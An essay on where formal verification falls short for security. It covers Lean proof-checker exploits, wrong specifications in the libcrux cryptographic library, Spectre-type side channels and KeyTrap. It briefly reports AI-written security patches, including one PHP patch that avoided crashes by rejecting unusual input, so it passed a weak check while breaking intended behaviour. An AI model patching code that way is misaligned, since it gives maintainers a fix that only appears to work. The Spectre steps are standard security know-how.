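James Hanson's exploit of January 2026 shows why the checker should not share memory with the program that produced the proof. He used a metaprogram to create a malformed number, which caused the kernel's fast arithmetic to accept two contradictory comparisons. He then used these to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Two checking tools accepted the result because they loaded Lean's compiled files, which contained the malformed number.

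Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, rejected this one. It exports a proof as text and reads the text back in, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof failed. Henrik Böving, who defended this design in Hanson's discussion, thinks attacks that corrupt memory would probably work on Rocq too. Exporting doesn't help when the error is in the rules the kernel applies, so issue 14576 also affected comparator.

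Users can also trust more code than they realize. Lean lets a proof run compiled code to settle a calculation, which is faster than having the kernel do it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function, found with GPT-5.6, whose compiled version returned a whole string where its logical definition returned an empty one. Together the two results gave a contradiction, though the kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the theorem's assumptions showed the extra reliance on compiled code, but someone has to read that list to notice it.

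A more ambitious defence is to prove the checker correct. Issue 14576 was a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logical rules, so completing a proof that the program follows the rules would have exposed it. Such a proof would have to assume that the rules are consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The proof also wouldn't cover the runtime, so a verified checker running on Lean's runtime could still have been affected by the overflowing counter.

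When someone finds an error in a checker, defenders can run their old proofs through the repaired version, and only proofs that relied on the error will fail. This normally takes computer time but no new reasoning, so it is far less work than the proof maintenance that seL4 needed after changes to its code. But defenders have to recheck often. Lean published five releases with kernel fixes between 22 July and 14 September, including 4.33.1, which Lean (2026) urged everyone on earlier versions to install. Upgrading the whole system can also break the scripts that generate proofs, as version 4.33.0 did by changing how Lean compares types. Defenders who keep their finished proofs in exported form should be able to avoid most of the work of repairing scripts, since an updated checker can read these proofs without running the scripts again.

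## libcrux: an error in the specification itself

Even a perfect proof checker can only show that a program meets its specification. In February 2026, outside auditors reported two 18-month-old mistakes in the specification for part of libcrux, a cryptographic library.

Cryspen, a company that sells high-assurance software, develops libcrux in Rust and has formally verified parts of it. Its engineers translate the Rust code into F*, a programming language for writing proofs, and prove that the code doesn't crash and matches a mathematical specification.

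On 5 February the consultancy Symbolic Software published five security flaws in libcrux and related libraries. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be very interested in one that a proof should have caught. The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported three. ("CE Labs" is the name that later editions of the post use for Cryspen.)

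Both firms have money at stake. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) notes that Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and formal verification, and its report on the three bugs ends by inviting readers to hire it. Each firm also accuses the other, openly or by implication, of behaving badly over the reports. The bugs are easier to judge because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

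### Rounding with the wrong constant

ML-KEM is a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and it should withstand attacks by quantum computers. It works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, the sender compresses a number to *d* bits, and the recipient expands it to roughly its original value. For a compressed value *x*, the standard defines the expanded value as 3,329*x*/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

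When a computer divides whole numbers, it drops the remainder. To round to the nearest whole number instead, a programmer adds half the divisor before dividing. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down. That is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but the author had used the same constant for both.

Take *d* = 10 and *x* = 1. The exact value is 3,329/1,024, or about 3.25, so the answer should be 3.

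- Correct formula: (3,329 + 512)/1,024 ≈ 3.75, which becomes 3.
- Specification: (3,329 + 1,664)/1,024 ≈ 4.88, which becomes 4.

The error grows as *d* gets smaller. ML-KEM uses *d* = 1 for the bits of the secret message, where 0 should expand to 0 and 1 to 1,665. The specification's formula expands 0 to 832, almost exactly halfway between the two correct values. ML-KEM deliberately adds small random errors to these numbers, so a program that used this formula would garble messages and fail even casual tests.

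The two formulas disagree on every input at four settings of *d*. At a fifth, *d* = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, so Symbolic Software's claim that they disagree on every input at all five settings is slightly too strong.

The specification also had a bug in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by first converting them into a different form, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. In one place, the specification didn't convert the product back, so it added polynomials in two different forms, which gives a meaningless result.

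The remaining bug was a false statement inside a proof. Under this statement, every number produced by a function that reads 12-bit values would fit into a single bit, but 12-bit values go up to 4,095. Someone had copied the statement from the function for one-bit values without changing the limit.

libcrux's Rust code was correct in all three places, so these bugs did not weaken anybody's encryption.

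### What Cryspen had proven and what it had only admitted

The checker should have rejected a proof that correct code met a wrong specification, but it wasn't set to check the proof. F* has an "admit" command that accepts a statement without proof, much like Isabelle's "sorry". According to Symbolic Software, libcrux's build system admitted the whole module that was supposed to connect ML-KEM's encryption code to the specification. By default, it also admitted any module on a list of slow ones, including the module with the false statement about 12-bit values. Symbolic Software found no setting or script in the repository that turned the slow checks on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed both modules as fully verified.

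Bhargavan writes in his post that Cryspen has to reverify all the code before accepting any change. That may be true of the default build, but that build skips the modules in question. He also writes that Cryspen has not verified all of libcrux, that its guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer. Cryspen does not appear to have published a reply to the three bugs.

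Anyone who tried to finish the proof would have failed and found the mistake, because the Rust function returns 3 where the specification requires 4. Symbolic Software argues that even completed proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition, but this code could not have been proved correct against that definition. The episode is therefore as much a failure of premise 1, that the proof has no hidden holes, as of premise 2.

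libcrux's specification error was detectable because people had written the code separately. The outcome would be worse if the code came from the specification. Kleppmann looks forward to AI that generates a program together with its proof, so that people no longer need to look at the code. Such an AI, if given the wrong formula, could write a program that computes 4, along with a valid proof.

Flaws in unproven code did more harm to users. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and how regularly they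 ran the proofs.

Specification errors also occur outside libcrux. Bhargavan reports that the developers of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F* code, had to correct their specifications twice in nine years.

### Other ways for a specification to fall short

In both of the libcrux specification errors, the specification described the wrong calculation. A specification can also be accurate in everything it covers and still leave users exposed.

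Often a specification omits a property. Programmers write cryptographic code to take the same time whatever the secret is, so that timing doesn't reveal it, but compilers sometimes undo this. Bhargavan acknowledges that Cryspen has no proof that the compiled library is free of such leaks, and he asks customers who worry about them to talk to the company first.

A rule that a program must never crash omits even more. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers tested AI-written patches for 112 security bugs. A third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash failed tests that the project's maintainers had written for the fix. One patch for the programming language PHP returned an error whenever the input looked unusual, which broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. That patch could satisfy a specification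 that only forbids crashes.

A proof's assumptions can be too strong for real use. The faulty 32-bit adding service is provably correct for every pair whose sum is at most 2,147,483,647, but customers can send pairs with larger sums. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes proofs about cryptographic code that assume every input is less than a prime number *p*. This is reasonable if the surrounding code rejects all other inputs. If it doesn't, an attacker can send an input that the theorem doesn't cover.

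In the extreme case, nothing ever meets the assumptions and the theorem holds trivially, because "if *A*, then *S*" is true whenever *A* is false. Klaus and colleagues mention another condition, that *p*² is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, which holds for the 31-bit primes in the code they studied. If someone reused the theorem with a 61-bit prime, the condition would never hold, and the theorem would be true of any program. Two theorems that an AI prover completed for them have a milder version of this problem. Each constrains a function's result only when the function returns successfully, so a function that always failed would satisfy both theorems.

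### How developers check a specification

For cryptographic standards, developers can use official test vectors, published inputs with their correct outputs. Cryspen already tests libcrux's code against standard vectors, which may be one reason the code was right. Testing the specification the same way requires running it as a program. The decompression formula is easy to run, and it gives a wrong answer for zero, the first obvious input. Bhargavan says Cryspen is trying out specifications written in Rust, which should make such tests routine.

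Test vectors are samples, so they can miss an error that affects only rare inputs. They also can't reveal omissions in the standard itself. Some specifications can't be run because they don't compute an output. For example, seL4's confidentiality theorem compares two possible states of a whole system.

Developers can also prove consequences that a correct specification ought to have. For ML-KEM, an obvious choice is that expanding a value and then compressing it again returns the original. Surprisingly, the wrong formula passes this test. Let *y* be the value it gives for *x*. Because division drops a remainder of at most 2ᵈ − 1, the number 2ᵈ*y* lies between 3,329*x* + 1,665 − 2ᵈ and 3,329*x* + 1,664. Compression adds 1,664, which gives a number between

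3,329*x* + 3,329 − 2ᵈ and 3,329*x* + 3,328.

It then divides by 3,329 and drops the remainder. Since 2ᵈ is at most 2,048, the result is always exactly *x*. Someone could therefore have proven a round-trip theorem, like the one for lean-zip, and felt reassured. Trying to prove that zero expands to zero would have revealed the error, but only if someone had thought to try it.

A check that takes more work is to have two teams write specifications independently and then prove them equivalent. The teams are unlikely to copy the same wrong constant, but they can both misread an ambiguous sentence in the standard or follow a standard that is wrong. The teams also have to be truly independent. In libcrux, the formal statement attached to the encryption function repeated the specification's mistake, even though the English comment above the same function described the missing conversion correctly.

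The last method is to plant bugs in the program and see whether the proof fails. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests, the system still passed verification. Planting bugs is good at revealing omitted properties, theorems that hold trivially, and proofs that nobody runs. Deleting the conversion step from libcrux's encryption code would presumably have left its verification passing. But the method tests only for the kinds of bug that someone thinks of planting. It also doesn't reveal a wrong specification that the program faithfully implements, because the planted bug makes the proof fail just as it would if the specification were correct.

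### Searching with and without the rule

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) shows how much it helps to have the right rule written down. It concerns bugs in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such bugs seldom cause a crash, so automated tools have no simple signal to look for.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes how the researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in a database, an image library and two compression libraries. They gave the model the source code from before each repair and three attempts per bug with each method. It succeeded if it produced an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions behaved differently. The researchers told it the intended rule in half of the experiment and had it guess the rule from the code in the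 other half.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses paths through the code | 0 | 13 (the analysis engine confirmed 2) |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

An informal correctness proof is an argument, written without a proof checker, that the code obeys its rules. If the code has a bug, the argument should fail somewhere. This method found all 21 bugs with the rule but missed 13 of them without it.

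The score of 21 out of 21 probably overstates how well a defender would do. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke and gave the model that rule. A defender has to write down many rules without knowing which ones the program violates, and may leave out the one that matters. The model may also have remembered some bugs from its training data. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. Memory could have helped in both halves of the experiment, although being given the rule may have helped the model remember the bug.

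Having to guess the rule handicaps attackers, but the handicap is shrinking. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, they found none, one and five, respectively. The same kind of guessing works against a proven component, where the attacker looks for something that users need but the specification omits.

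A published specification could greatly help attackers find violations in unproven programs that are supposed to follow it, though the maintainers of those programs can search for the violations first. It doesn't help attackers violate the specification in a component with a valid proof.

The study suggests that defenders do most of the work of finding a logic bug when they write the rule down, even before anyone attempts a formal proof. AI models can propose rules, but people have to check them, because a model that infers rules from faulty code may treat the fault as intended. It could conclude from the 32-bit adding service, for example, that large sums are supposed to wrap round. In another project, Anthropic had an agent infer properties of popular Python libraries and test them. The agent reported hundreds of potential bugs, which the researchers reviewed laboriously to remove false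 alarms.

### Short specifications and software that has none

Kleppmann accepts that if proofs became easy to produce, the hard part would be defining the specification. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he thinks AI could translate between formal and ordinary language with manageable risk.

libcrux gives this view some support. The wrong constant was in a definition three lines long, and Symbolic Software says that it took "one fork and a careful read" to find all three bugs. An auditor could not have checked the whole implementation so easily. But the definition's author was an expert, the official standard was available for comparison, and the mistake still lasted 18 months. A short specification makes an audit affordable, but someone still has to do it.

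Most software has no official standard to check it against. Klaus and colleagues found that human engineers still designed the specifications even when AI wrote some of the proofs. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

Many exploitable flaws in such software are flaws only because the program does something its owners didn't intend. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were memory errors, crashes and similar faults that fuzzers find well. In PHP, Java and Python programs, the most common problem was broken access control, where a program checks who a user is but not what that user may do. Outsiders can't confirm these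 figures because Palo Alto Networks has not named the projects. The figures also differ sharply from Anthropic's dashboard, where about two-thirds of the published flaws were memory errors. The mix of flaws evidently depends on which software people search and how.

General rules such as memory safety are the same for every program, so one specification can serve them all. Access rules are often just as short, but each organisation has its own. A hospital might require that only a patient's own doctors can read that patient's records. It must then decide what happens in an emergency or when a doctor changes departments, and another hospital could reasonably decide differently. An AI model can turn either hospital's decisions into formal rules and prove that the software follows them, but the hospital has to make them first.

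## Spectre: attacks on behaviour that the proof does not model

Spectre, a family of attacks published in January 2018, makes correct programs leak secrets through parts of the processor that formal models usually leave out. Nobody could have found these attacks by comparing a program with its official standard, the way a reader could have spotted libcrux's wrong constant.

### How a correct program leaks a secret

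A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. If a program's next step depends on the value being read, a fast processor predicts that step and starts executing it instead of waiting, which engineers call speculative execution. This saves time unless the prediction is wrong, in which case the processor discards the results and takes the correct path.

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed the danger with a fragment of code like this:

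if *x* < *length*, then *y* = B[256 × A[*x*]]

A is an array of 16 public bytes, *length* is 16, and *x* comes from an untrusted source. The check keeps *x* from indexing past the end of A. Suppose the program's memory holds a secret byte, 83, where A[1000] would be if the array were longer. An attacker who can call this code and time reads from B can discover the secret in five steps.

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of *x*, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
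2. The attacker pushes *length* and B out of the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data.
3. The attacker sends *x* = 1000. While *length* is on its way from main memory, the processor reads A[1000], which is 83, and then requests B[256 × 83], or B[21,248]. This brings that part of B into the cache.
4. *length* arrives, and 1000 is not less than 16. The processor discards its work, but that part of B stays in the cache.
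5. The attacker times reads of B[0], B[256], B[512] and so on. Only B[21,248] is fast, and 21,248 / 256 = 83.

The factor of 256 ensures that each possible secret affects a different part of the cache. Kocher and colleagues' test program read about 10 kilobytes a second this way on a tablet computer. They found the weakness in Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and wrote a JavaScript version that read private memory from the Chrome browser. Chrome's developers had already made its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, so the JavaScript version used a second thread that counted continuously as its clock.

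The functional-correctness theorem for this code states that *y* becomes B[256 × A[*x*]] if *x* is less than 16 and otherwise doesn't change. The theorem stays true throughout, because *y* doesn't change when *x* is 1000.

The processor is correct too, in the usual sense. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) explain this with a model in which each state visible to a program corresponds to many hidden states, which differ in the contents of the caches and predictors. A processor is correct if it always reaches a hidden state that matches the right visible one. A cache holding B[21,248] and one holding B[21,504] both match the same visible state, so even a processor fully proved to implement its instruction set could reveal the secret.

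### What the attacker can observe

To rule out such leaks, a specification has to compare two runs with different secrets, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does. Let *p* be the public input, *k* the secret, and *O*(*p*, *k*) everything the attacker observes. The program satisfies noninterference if

for all *p*, *k* and *k′*: *O*(*p*, *k*) = *O*(*p*, *k′*).

The attacker then learns nothing about the secret. The protection such a theorem offers depends on what *O* includes, and attackers have repeatedly found something that *O* omits.

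| What *O* includes | What it omits | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Running time | Timing attacks on cryptography, since 1996 |
| Outputs and running time | Which memory the program used | Cache attacks, since the mid-2000s |
| Every memory address and branch (the "constant-time" model) | Reads after a wrong prediction | Spectre, 2018 |
| The same, including mispredicted branches | Other kinds of prediction and prefetching | GoFetch, 2024; SLAP and FLOP, 2025 |

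A cache attack can succeed even if the victim program always takes the same total time to run. The attacker fills the cache with their own data, lets the victim run, and then measures how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used.

The constant-time model covers this, because it assumes the attacker sees every address and branch. The fragment above still passes, because when *x* is 1000, the check fails and the program skips the reads, whether the secret is 83 or 84.

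To represent Spectre, the model needs another variable. Let *d* be the list of the processor's predictions, and let the attacker choose it. A program is speculatively constant-time if

for all *p*, *k*, *k′* and *d*: *O*(*p*, *k*, *d*) = *O*(*p*, *k′*, *d*).

The fragment now fails because, if *d* predicts that the check will succeed, the program uses position 21,248 of B when the secret is 83 and position 21,504 when it is 84.

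Processors also make predictions that don't involve branches. A prefetcher loads data before the program reads it. In some Apple chips, the prefetcher treats values that look like addresses as addresses, and the GoFetch attack used this to recover keys from constant-time cryptographic code. The Hacker News' *New SLAP & FLOP Attacks Expose Apple M-Series Chips* (2025) describes attacks that exploit a chip's predictions of the address or result of a memory read and can expose data from Safari and Chrome. A proof that considers only mispredicted branches does not cover any of these attacks.

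Compilers can also undo a programmer's precautions. ML-KEM expands a secret bit *b* to 0 or 1,665. A careful programmer computes 1,665 × *b*, which needs no branch. A compiler may replace this with "if *b* is 1, then 1,665, otherwise 0", which gives the same result but branches on the secret. This change is consistent with a theorem like CompCert's, that translation preserves a program's results.

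D'Silva and colleagues identified several standard compiler optimisations that preserve a program's meaning but can leak secrets (cited in Böhme 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). One deletes writes whose results the program never uses, such as the one that erases a key from memory. The remedy is to prove that the compiled program is constant-time, or that the compiler preserves this property. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala's 2025 constant-time proofs extend to compilers for this reason.

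### Rowhammer and Zenbleed: when the machine computes the wrong thing

Rowhammer attackers can flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, and so change data they have no right to change. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps whatever a program last wrote there. A flipped bit breaks that assumption, and the program may then return wrong results or grant access rights it should have refused. Adding noninterference to the specification wouldn't help, because premise 3 has failed, not premise 2.

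Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors, also belongs here. It let one program read data that others were using on the same machine, but it did so because the processor did not do what its instruction set requires.

The usual remedy for such faults is better hardware, but a proof can also account for them. Dullien proved that one version of his password server withstands an attacker who flips a single bit. Rowhammer attackers can flip more than one, so a proof against them would need a model that allows multiple flips.

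### Software repairs and their limits

A programmer can repair the fragment by using only the last four binary digits of *x*, which always gives a number from 0 to 15. For *x* = 1000 the result is 8, so the processor reads A[8], which is public, even after a wrong prediction. For any *d*, the address in B no longer depends on the secret, so the repaired fragment is speculatively constant-time.

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine at Google, proved in their model that one software defence against this variant was correct. But they knew of no software defence against all the variants, and found that hostile code could read everything in its own process. Google therefore stopped relying on the programming language to keep websites' data apart and separated the sites into different processes instead.

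Processor makers and operating system developers have added defences against Spectre, but researchers keep getting past them. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports an attack by two MIT researchers that took 18 minutes to read Linux's password file. The attack, TONTOU, gets past defences that wipe or isolate the branch predictor before sensitive code runs. It corrupts the predictor again between the wipe and the next prediction.

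According to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*, this moment can be just two instructions long on AMD processors. The researchers obtained the password file in five of ten attempts, at about five bytes a second. At that rate, an attacker who had found a 32-byte key could read it in about six seconds. AMD released a patch. Intel plans no further defence because it thinks a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

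In September 2026 the research group VUSec disclosed another variant, Branch Target Reuse. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as an attack on just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs. When a compiler replaces old code with new code in the same place, the processor may still jump to a destination it recorded while running the old code. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reports leak rates of up to 5.7 kilobytes a second on Intel processors, more than half the rate of the 2018 test program.

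### Contracts between hardware and software

Both of these attacks succeeded because nobody had guaranteed what the processor would do. A hardware-software contract is such a guarantee. Let *C*(*p*, *k*) be what the contract allows a processor to reveal while it runs a program, and let *H*(*p*, *k*) be what the real processor reveals. The processor honours the contract if, for every program and for all *p*, *k* and *k′*,

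*C*(*p*, *k*) = *C*(*p*, *k′*) implies *H*(*p*, *k*) = *H*(*p*, *k′*).

Software developers can then prove the left-hand equation for their own program, while the manufacturer is responsible for the implication. Testers can also check a contract by looking for a program and two secrets that make the left-hand side true and the right-hand side false. A single example disproves the implication. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tool, Revizor, that finds violations of contracts about speculation without access to the processor's design.

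An instruction set alone does not determine whether a chip is vulnerable to Spectre. In 2018 the RISC-V Foundation stated that no announced chip that used RISC-V, an open instruction set, was vulnerable. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* reports that researchers have since attacked two commercial designs with all the major variants, and leaked kernel memory from one at 338 bytes a second. Chips that run the same programs can differ in what they predict and how far ahead they run, so Lyu and colleagues warn that developers have to test each defence on each design until RISC-V has a standard instruction that is guaranteed to stop speculation.

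### Time protection in seL4

Most of these attacks end with the attacker measuring traces that the victim left in shared hardware. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) modified seL4 so that programs in different security domains share as little of that hardware as possible.

When the kernel switches a processor core from one domain to another, it resets the small caches and predictors inside the core. The reset time depends on what the previous program did, so the kernel always waits as long as the slowest possible reset would take. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's own use of the cache could carry information between domains. The kernel also turns off or divides up interrupts, which one domain could use to signal to another.

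Larger caches take too long to reset, so the kernel divides them between domains instead. A page of memory can occupy only certain positions in such a cache, known as the page's colour. A cache of *S* bytes, with *w* places for data at each position and pages of *P* bytes, has *S*/(*wP*) colours, so an 8-megabyte cache with 16 places and 4-kilobyte pages has 128. If two domains get 64 colours each, neither can push the other's data out, but each has only half the cache.

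Ge and colleagues describe the overhead on ARM and x86 processors as low, but they could not close every channel because mainstream processors contained predictors and prefetchers that no instruction could fully reset. A later team added fence.t, an instruction that resets all such components, to an open-source RISC-V core. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that fence.t closed all the known channels on that core. It enlarged the chip by 0.4% and took no longer than flushing the data cache, which the kernel had to do anyway. A faster and more complex processor has more hidden state to reset, so the instruction could take longer and need more chip area.

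Buckley and colleagues also worked on the proof. Nobody can predict the exact order in which a modern processor uses memory, so they reasoned about the set of all addresses that a domain might touch. They proved that a system has time protection if this set always stays within the domain's share and the hardware meets a list of requirements. As of 2023, they had not connected the result to seL4's main proofs. The result applies only to a single core running one program at a time, and to domains that never communicate. It also does not cover a server whose own calculations take longer for some secrets than for others, which the server's programmer has to prevent.

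### What processor makers would have to guarantee

For proofs to exclude these leaks, manufacturers would have to make several promises and keep them in each new model.

- Software can reset every cache, predictor and prefetcher inside a core, in a time that doesn't depend on what the core was doing.
- Software can divide up all other hardware that programs share. This includes the connection to main memory, which Ge and colleagues left out because current processors probably can't divide it well enough.
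- The manual states which instructions take the same time for all data, and what the processor may read or reveal when it predicts wrongly.
- Memory keeps its contents, and instructions do what the manual says.

In 2018, Kocher and colleagues called for instruction sets to define what processors may leak. The obstacle is mainly commercial. Processors are fast partly because they adapt to what programs have recently done, but this means that their timing can reveal what those programs did. Manufacturers also deliberately leave the details of this adaptation undefined so that they can change them in the next model.

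New optimisations keep adding channels. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an Intel unit for AI calculations, which partly shuts down to save power. The resulting delays can help an observer infer whether an AI model's training data included a particular piece of data. The unit was saving power as its designers intended, so Intel had no bug to fix.

### AI and the search for hardware leaks

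AI does not yet appear to have found a new processor side channel, at least in published work, but it can already do some of the research. Lyu and colleagues built a team of AI agents that designs experiments, runs them on an unfamiliar chip and infers properties relevant to Spectre, such as how many return addresses the chip remembers. The researchers tested the agents on 16 properties of a commercial RISC-V chip for which they had reliable answers. The agents were right in 81.3% of individual attempts, and got 15 of the 16 properties right at least once in five attempts. They tended to settle on an explanation before ruling out the alternatives, so the researchers added a program that checks the evidence first.

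Writing a working attack seems to be harder. *uGen* (2026) reports that language models trying to write attacks of this kind make recurring mistakes, such as misplacing instructions.

The nearest thing to an AI discovery is in software. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used language models to find 39 previously unreported measurements that an ordinary iPhone app can take through the operating system. Combined with known measurements, these identified with 98.1% accuracy which of 100 apps was in use. Without the known ones, accuracy was still 95.0%, so blocking those would have achieved little. The method would need new measuring techniques to work on processors, but there is no obvious reason why somebody couldn't develop them.

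Better search tools would help both sides, since defenders can use Lyu and colleagues' agents to check whether a defence works on a particular chip. But a defender who finds a hardware leak often has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, and the manufacturer may decide to do nothing, as Intel did in response to TONTOU.

### Is a guarantee about a real machine ever more than an empirical claim?

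Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, thinks Spectre illustrates a general problem. A proof is about a model, and no proof can settle the empirical question of whether a real machine behaves like that model. An attacker can violate an assumption, work at a level of detail that the model omits, or exploit a property that nobody knew was necessary. Böhme concludes that people must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. He recommends treating a proof as one step in a cycle: testers attack the verified system, and developers correct the model and redo the proof.

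One of his examples is that Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality, but the theorem never covered timing, and seL4's developers had said so before 2018. The example still illustrates a specification gap, because users who took "confidentiality" in its everyday sense were exposed.

Böhme's main point is right, so no physical system should be called proven secure without qualification. Proofs are still useful, though. Böhme himself counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built, and accepts that their proofs exclude large classes of flaws. For those classes, attackers can only target the proofs' assumptions, which defenders can list and test.

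Some evidence suggests that such testing works. Böhme reports that Bognar and colleagues examined two small processor designs with security proofs, found nine assumptions behind the proofs, and turned each into a successful attack. A team could feasibly check nine assumptions, but the designers had evidently not checked these well enough.

A list of assumptions can also be short and still leave an attacker plenty to search. "The hardware does not leak secrets through timing" is a single assumption, yet Spectre, FLOP, TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse all violate it, and nobody knows how many other attacks would. Contracts and instructions like fence.t could replace it with narrower assumptions that people can test one at a time. Until manufacturers offer these, attackers can still benefit from searching further for timing leaks on mainstream processors, even when the software has a complete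 proof of functional correctness.

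## KeyTrap: denial of service in software that follows its standard

A program that leaks no data and gives only correct answers can still fail its users by taking too long. KeyTrap (CVE-2023-50387), made public in February 2024, is a flaw of this kind in DNSSEC, a security standard for the internet's address system. If a program followed the standard, one malicious reply could stall it for minutes or even hours.

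### One reply, 197,880 checks

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Internet providers and companies run programs called resolvers, which look up names for their users. With DNSSEC, the owner of a name signs its records so that resolvers can detect forgeries. In December 2023, about 31% of web users relied on resolvers that check these signatures.

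An owner may have several keys at once, for example while replacing an old one. Each signature therefore carries a 16-bit number, the key tag, that helps the resolver pick the right key. The tag is a simple sum over the key's data, so two keys can share a tag. The standards require resolvers to try every key with a matching tag, and strongly recommend trying every signature until one proves valid. Both rules keep names reachable when some keys or signatures are out of date.

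*The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker can exploit these rules. The attacker publishes *k* keys with the same tag and *s* invalid signatures that refer to it. A resolver that looks up the attacker's domain tries every key on every signature and always fails, so it makes *k* × *s* checks. In the tests, one reply held 582 keys and 340 signatures. The resulting 197,880 checks take about three minutes at slightly under a millisecond each.

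| Resolver | Stall after one request | Reason for a longer or shorter stall |
|---|---|---|
| Knot | 51 seconds | It accepted only 126 keys |
| PowerDNS | 170 seconds | |
| Stubby | 184 seconds | |
| Akamai CacheServe | 186 seconds | |
| Unbound | 17 minutes | It repeated the failed lookup five times |
| BIND 9 | 16.3 hours | It searched its list of keys inefficiently |

To find the next key to try, BIND searched its list from the start until it reached an untried one. The first key took one step, the second took two and the last took 582, which adds up to about 170,000 steps for each signature and 58 million for the whole reply. With two or three keys, the wasted steps would be too few to notice.

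These tests used one processor core, but more cores did not solve the problem. About one malicious request every seven seconds kept a resolver with four parallel threads out of service throughout a two-hour test.

The rule about keys dates from 1999, and BIND had followed it since 2000. Some specialists had worried about matching tags, and a student had looked for an attack, but nobody had built a practical one.

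### Why a proven resolver would have had the same flaw

Suppose somebody had proven a resolver correct against the standard before 2024. A natural specification would be:

accept a record if and only if at least one matching key validates at least one signature.

A resolver that tries every pair meets this specification, so the proof would have succeeded even though one reply could have stalled the resolver.

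The proof would even have made the repair harder. A resolver that stops after 16 failures violates the specification, because it rejects a record whose only valid pair comes seventeenth. Heftrig and colleagues point out that all the patches violate the standard in some respect. The developers of a verified resolver would therefore have had to change the specification before proving the patched version correct.

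The rule about signatures is only a recommendation, so a resolver could have tried only one signature and still met the mandatory requirements. A malicious reply would then have caused 582 checks, taking about half a second, so two or three requests a second would have kept a processor core busy. In a test of this weaker attack on Unbound, ten requests a second blocked more than 99% of ordinary requests.

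Developers needed several attempts to find limits that worked, because Heftrig and colleagues kept breaking the patches.

- Akamai first allowed 32 failed checks per request. The researchers spread the work over more requests, and 150 a second stalled the resolver again.
- BIND allowed no failed checks at all. But resolvers also compare keys with fingerprints that the parent domain publishes, and the limit did not cover this work. Ten requests a second that exploited it blocked over 72% of ordinary requests.
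- Akamai then accepted at most four keys with the same tag. The researchers replied with hundreds of valid signatures on different records, which never reached the limit on failures.
- Akamai's final version also limited the total number of checks for replies of that type to eight. It lost no ordinary requests in the tests.

These limits should rarely affect honest domain owners. Among the million most popular domains, the researchers found only two that had keys with matching tags, and neither had more than two such keys.

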